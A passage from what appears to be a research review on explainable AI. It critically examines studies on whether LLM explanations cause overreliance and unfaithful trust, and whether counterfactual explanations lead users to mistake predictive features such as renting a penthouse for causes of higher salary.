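*Justified or Just Convincing?*, a 2026 paper on whether users can spot errors, cites several studies in which explanations increased acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, as would happen if explanations only made people more trusting. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested for this effect using Indian engineering entrance exam problems that most participants could not solve. Each person judged eight answers from a language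 model, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for judging correctly. The five groups of 25 people differed in what accompanied each answer.

| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 |
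| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7 | 46.9 |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The full reasoning led people to accept many more right answers but did not increase their acceptance of wrong ones. One-sided arguments did increase acceptance of wrong answers, but only by about four of the roughly 100 judgements each group made of such answers. The benefit of giving arguments on both sides is more promising, but it amounts to about seven judgements, so it also needs a larger study.

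Explanations helped more in a study of questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5 chosen so that six were right and four wrong. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its answer found the right one 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.5 per cent for those who also saw its explanation. The explanation also raised agreement with the model's right answers from 62.5 to 89.2 per cent. Overall, people who saw the explanation were right 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 48.5 per cent for people who saw only the answer and 60 per cent for the model.

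That is good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, though the study had only 20 people per group. The accuracy result is firmer, because Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic for accuracy and for correcting errors, and one of the two may be a mistake. Even with explanations, people left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI system's answer, then saw an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when they saw the answer, and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Confidence changed only after the explanation, rising from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

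One plausible reason for the difference is that a reader can check an argument about an LSAT question against the text of the question. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's argument that explanations seldom improve decisions because they seldom help people verify the answer. But the quality of the explanations may also have mattered, since those for the puzzles came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or were heatmaps from another program.

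*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) further supports the idea that checking matters. Explanations made participants rely more on a language model's answers, including wrong ones. Participants relied less on wrong answers when they noticed an explanation was inconsistent or when the answer came with clickable sources. The sources also increased their reliance on right answers.

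All these experiments used questions with known answers. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a language model's output is often partly correct, or a matter of opinion, which makes overreliance much harder to measure in ordinary use.

### Fidelity

Tešić's thesis also raises the problem of fidelity, or how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. Neural networks, unlike Bayesian networks, are too opaque for people to explain their output by inspecting them, so programmers often use a second program to explain it afterwards. Suppose a neural network detects pneumonia on X-rays by recognising a hospital's label in the corner of the image. An explanation that pointed to a shadow on the lung would make medical sense but misdescribe what the network did.

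Tešić saw that an explanation's fidelity might raise or lower trust. Higher-fidelity explanations tend to be harder to understand, which could reduce trust. But users who expect fidelity may lose trust if they do not get it.

The second possibility depends on users noticing, and the evidence suggests they often don't. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI system reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments and 56.5 per cent of the full written reasoning. Yet a different model had written the one-sided arguments after the answer was fixed, so they could not have recorded how the first model reached it. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, in which participants trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones when they saw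 the two kinds separately.

Yanda Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that the intermediate steps reasoning models write out before answering do not always reveal what led to the answer either. Users of the leading commercial models may not even see these steps, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show them a summary instead.

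## How counterfactual explanations of AI predictions change beliefs about causes

An explanation can describe an AI system accurately and still give someone a false belief about the world. Suppose a system predicts that Tom earns less than £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that it would have predicted a higher salary if he had rented a penthouse. This may be true of the system, which has learned that people in penthouses tend to earn more, but renting a penthouse will not raise Tom's salary.

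A counterfactual explanation states how an AI system's output would have differed if some input had been different. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, asked whether such explanations lead people to mistake the signs of a high salary for its causes.

### Why developers use them, and how they can mislead

Developers can produce counterfactual explanations without knowing how a model works internally. They change the inputs and rerun the model until the output changes, usually looking for the smallest input change that has this effect. According to *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025), researchers first proposed the method in 2014 to explain why a program had labelled a website as adult content. The explanation listed words whose removal would have changed the label.

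Counterfactual explanations also answer the kind of question people often have, such as why a bank refused a loan instead of approving it, and they suggest what to change. An applicant who learns that the bank's system would have approved the loan at an income of £30,000 knows what income to aim for.

In the loan example, the bank's system decides who gets a loan, so an applicant whose income reaches £30,000, with everything else unchanged, will get one even if income has no effect on repayment. In the penthouse example, the system only predicts Tom's salary, which his employer sets, so Tom can change the prediction without changing his salary.

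A feature can strongly predict an outcome without causing it. Suppose half of all employees earn at least £30,000, and 5 per cent of that half rent a penthouse, compared with 0.5 per cent of those who earn less. By Bayes's rule, an employee who rents a penthouse has a 91 per cent chance of earning at least £30,000. But in a Bayesian network whose arrows stand for causes, the arrow runs from salary to penthouse. If Tom rents one because a friend advised it, his choice no longer depends on his salary, so it isn't evidence about his salary. The probability that he earns at least £30,000 stays at 50 per cent.

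Shmueli and colleagues warn that counterfactual explanations can lead people to make changes that have no effect, because the explanations rely on correlations in the training data that may not match real-world causes. Tešić and Hahn add that a model may leave out a real cause or give it too little weight, because many training methods favour simpler models.

People may be especially likely to miss this because they use counterfactuals to think about causes. Tešić and Hahn describe an experiment about a runner who takes a painkiller that causes fatigue and then loses a race. People blamed the painkiller more when the runner could have taken one without that side effect than when the alternative would have been just as tiring. The experts who explained Bayesian networks also compared what each possible cause would have led to. Someone who hears what the system would have predicted "if Tom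 had rented a penthouse" may well think the penthouse is a cause.

### Advising Tom

In Experiment 1, 93 people were asked to advise Tom, a friend who wanted a higher salary. Thirty heard nothing about AI. Another 31 learned that an AI system had used various factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000, which was close to the UK median. The remaining 32 also received a counterfactual explanation for each factor.

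The nine factors included education and sector of employment, which are plausible causes of a higher salary. An office plant and a smart watch seem irrelevant, while expensive clothes, expensive haircuts and a penthouse are more likely to result from a high salary. The other two were hours of sleep and frequent skiing trips. Each explanation was that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had had that one thing.

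Participants answered two questions about each factor on a scale from 0 to 100. For the penthouse, for example, they rated whether they would expect people with one to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom rent one in the hope of raising his salary.

The argument depends on separating how well a factor predicts salary from whether people would recommend it as a way to raise salary. Living in a penthouse should rate high as a predictor and low as a recommendation. If explanations raised both ratings, participants might have learned that the factors predict salary better than they had thought, and changed their advice to match. If explanations raise only the recommendations, people seem to be drawing a conclusion about causes that their prediction ratings don't support.

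Tešić and Hahn found that recommendations were higher with an explanation than with the prediction alone (p < .001), but expectations were not detectably higher (p = .36). The effect on recommendations came from the seven factors other than education and sector. People already recommended those two strongly, so an explanation could not raise their recommendations as much.

Experiment 2 repeated this with 271 people and tested a remedy. Half of the participants in each condition read a note, once on a separate page and again before they answered. Those who had heard about the AI system read that "AI systems learn correlations in data" and that a factor correlated with a higher salary does not necessarily cause it. People who received explanations also read that these described the correlations the system had found, not what actually causes higher salaries.

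The table compares the groups that did not see the note. Each figure is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ.

| Comparison | Expectation, Experiment 1 | Recommendation, Experiment 1 | Expectation, Experiment 2 | Recommendation, Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI and prediction alone | .03 | .74 | .001 | < .001 |
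| Prediction alone and prediction with explanation | .36 | < .001 | .31 | .02 |
| No AI and prediction with explanation | .002 | < .001 | < .001 | < .001 |

The main result appeared again, but with weaker evidence. (The article's main text gives .02 for the comparison between no AI and the prediction alone, but the appendix gives that figure for the comparison between the prediction alone and the explanation.) In Experiment 2, people also made stronger recommendations after hearing only the prediction, so a counterfactual explanation may not be necessary to make people think of a factor as a cause.

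Among people who received explanations, the note lowered recommendations (p = .01) to about the level of people who had received only the prediction. Their recommendations were still higher than those of people who had heard nothing about AI. The note seems to have removed the added effect of the explanation but not the effect of the prediction.

### How strong is the evidence?

The effect in Experiment 1 was small. Tešić and Hahn give an effect size of 0.03, meaning that the group people were in accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings. They graph the ratings but do not print averages, so it is hard to say how many points an explanation added.

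The effect size of 0.03 fits the test result for recommendations only if the test counted 837 separate ratings, nine from each of the 93 people. With one score per person, the same test result would give an effect size of about 0.28. Nine ratings from one person are not independent, and treating them as if they were can make p-values too small. If the analysis in Experiment 2 worked the same way, its results of .02 and .01 would be less reliable.

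The conclusion needs a direct test of whether the effects on recommendations and expectations differ, which Tešić and Hahn do not report. Their fourth experiment on trust also needed a direct test of whether two effects differed.

By the Bayesian standard Tešić and Hahn use elsewhere, someone who learns that people with office plants earn more may be right to recommend a plant slightly more than before. If plants did raise salaries, people with plants would tend to earn more, so the correlation is weak evidence that plants help. However, learning of the correlation should also raise the expectation that people with plants earn more, and the explanations had no detectable effect on that expectation.

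A recommendation is also an imperfect measure of a belief about causes. Some questions had participants assume that Tom had the time and money, so that they would not weigh these against the benefits. But if time and money do not matter, even a tiny chance of a higher salary makes a plant worth recommending. It would have been simpler to ask whether the plant would raise his salary.

The groups also received different information. People who received only the prediction were told that they did not know how important each factor was. Those who received explanations learned that each factor could change the prediction by itself. A fairer comparison would give another group the same information in different words, for example by telling them that the system gives a lot of weight to office plants.

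Finally, the AI system was imaginary, and each explanation mentioned one factor. Tešić and Hahn suggest that explanations with several factors might change beliefs less, because people find simple explanations more convincing. They also expect the effect to be at least as large for unfamiliar topics. Most people already have some idea of what raises a salary, and explanations most clearly affected beliefs about factors that people did not already see as causes.

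### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

In four experiments published in 2023, psychologists at Trinity College Dublin compared familiar and unfamiliar topics. One imaginary app predicted whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, and another predicted whether a chemical was safe to handle. Some participants read counterfactual explanations, for example that a man would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach. Others read causal explanations with the same content, for example that he was under the limit because he had drunk on a full stomach.

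In the first experiment, 177 people rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but the counterfactual explanations made them no better at predicting the app's decisions in new cases. They predicted 66 per cent of decisions correctly for alcohol and 56 per cent for chemicals, where guessing would have given 50. In the second, 173 people decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical themselves. Counterfactual explanations brought their decisions closer to the app's than causal ones did. This is useful when the app is right, as it was in this experiment.

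For the last two experiments, the researchers reversed all the app's decisions and explanations, so that drinking less could put someone over the limit. With alcohol, people mostly kept to what they knew and agreed with the app in only 42 or 43 per cent of cases. With chemicals, they agreed in 52 or 53 per cent, and the explanations got higher ratings for helpfulness than those about alcohol. This gives some support to Tešić and Hahn's expectation, since people can't reject a wrong explanation on a subject they know nothing about. The support is limited because 52 per cent is close to guessing and the researchers didn't ask participants what they thought caused what. The alcohol app also used real causes of a high blood-alcohol level, so reading its correct explanations as causal would have done no harm.

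Knowledge can also lead people to reject a correct explanation. One of the Dublin psychologists gives the example of a system that predicts poor grass growth on a farm, with the explanation that growth would have been good with fewer weeds. A farmer who knows that the soil is poor may dismiss the weeds as a cause, much as people explain away one cause when they learn of another.

Counterfactual explanations can give people false beliefs about the AI system as well as about the world. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a system that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. Seven assumed that the factors in a counterfactual explanation were the ones that had mattered most to the original score. This doesn't follow, because the smallest change that would raise a score may not involve the factors that affected it most. One person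 still held this assumption after reading a separate explanation of which factors had mattered.

### What a developer can do

Developers have some reason to keep counterfactual explanations. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, found signs that these explanations increased people's reliance on correct predictions and reduced mental effort, although some people may have found them harder to understand. But developers seldom check how people interpret them. Only 7 per cent of papers that propose a way of generating counterfactual explanations include any evaluation with users, according to *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026).

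The easiest improvement is to add a warning like the one in Experiment 2. The control group read a note saying that correlation does not imply causation, and it did not detectably lower their recommendations, so the warning probably did more than make everyone cautious. But participants answered straight after reading the warning, and nobody tested whether the effect lasts. The warning also seems to have lowered recommendations for almost all the factors, whereas a good one would discourage people from recommending the penthouse but not a degree that might really help.

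Xuan and colleagues' results suggest that a warning works better when it comes with the information people were looking for. They tested 316 people on two other kinds of explanation, scores for how much each factor had contributed and curves showing how the prediction changes as one factor varies. Participants were supposed to say when a question could not be answered from the explanation. Those given the explanation and a brief description of it did so for 28.7 per cent of such questions about the scores and 16.4 per cent about the curves. Other groups reached about 50 and 34 per cent after using a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits when they became relevant. When the chatbot also supplied a second explanation that did answer the question, the figures rose to 65.7 and 60.6 per cent. For Tom, this would mean telling him that the penthouse only affects the prediction and giving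 him evidence about what does raise salaries.

That evidence could come from a causal model, and *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes how to compute a counterfactual from one. The program changes one factor, updates everything that factor affects, and recomputes the outcome, while holding fixed the other influences on the person that the model does not explain. If Tom rents a penthouse, his salary stays the same, because renting a penthouse does not affect salary. The method would also help the loan applicant by showing side effects that an ordinary counterfactual explanation can miss. Moving to a better-paid job raises income but shortens the time spent with the current employer, which might count against the application.

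Basing counterfactual explanations on causes is difficult because somebody has to know the causes. Tešić and Hahn point out that the vast majority of methods for generating these explanations ignore causes, and Shmueli and colleagues doubt that any obvious theory can guide a model of something like loan default. A program with the wrong causal model would give bad advice too, and users would have more reason to believe it.

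Developers can also limit explanations to factors people are able to change. This avoids useless advice, such as telling applicants that they should have been older. But developers may not know which changes people find easy. In a pilot study with 20 people, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that users preferred the explanation with the smallest change, by a standard measure, in only 64 per cent of cases. When nothing can be changed, a counterfactual explanation may add little. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of explanations for smart homes and offices, notes that in such cases the counterfactual explanation differed from a causal one only in wording.

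This limit would not have protected Tom, because he can rent a penthouse. The explanation should include only changes that would help him, and choosing those again requires knowledge of causes. Developers should apply the limit only to advice, because applicants and the regulator need to know if a different race would have changed the decision, even though applicants cannot change their race.
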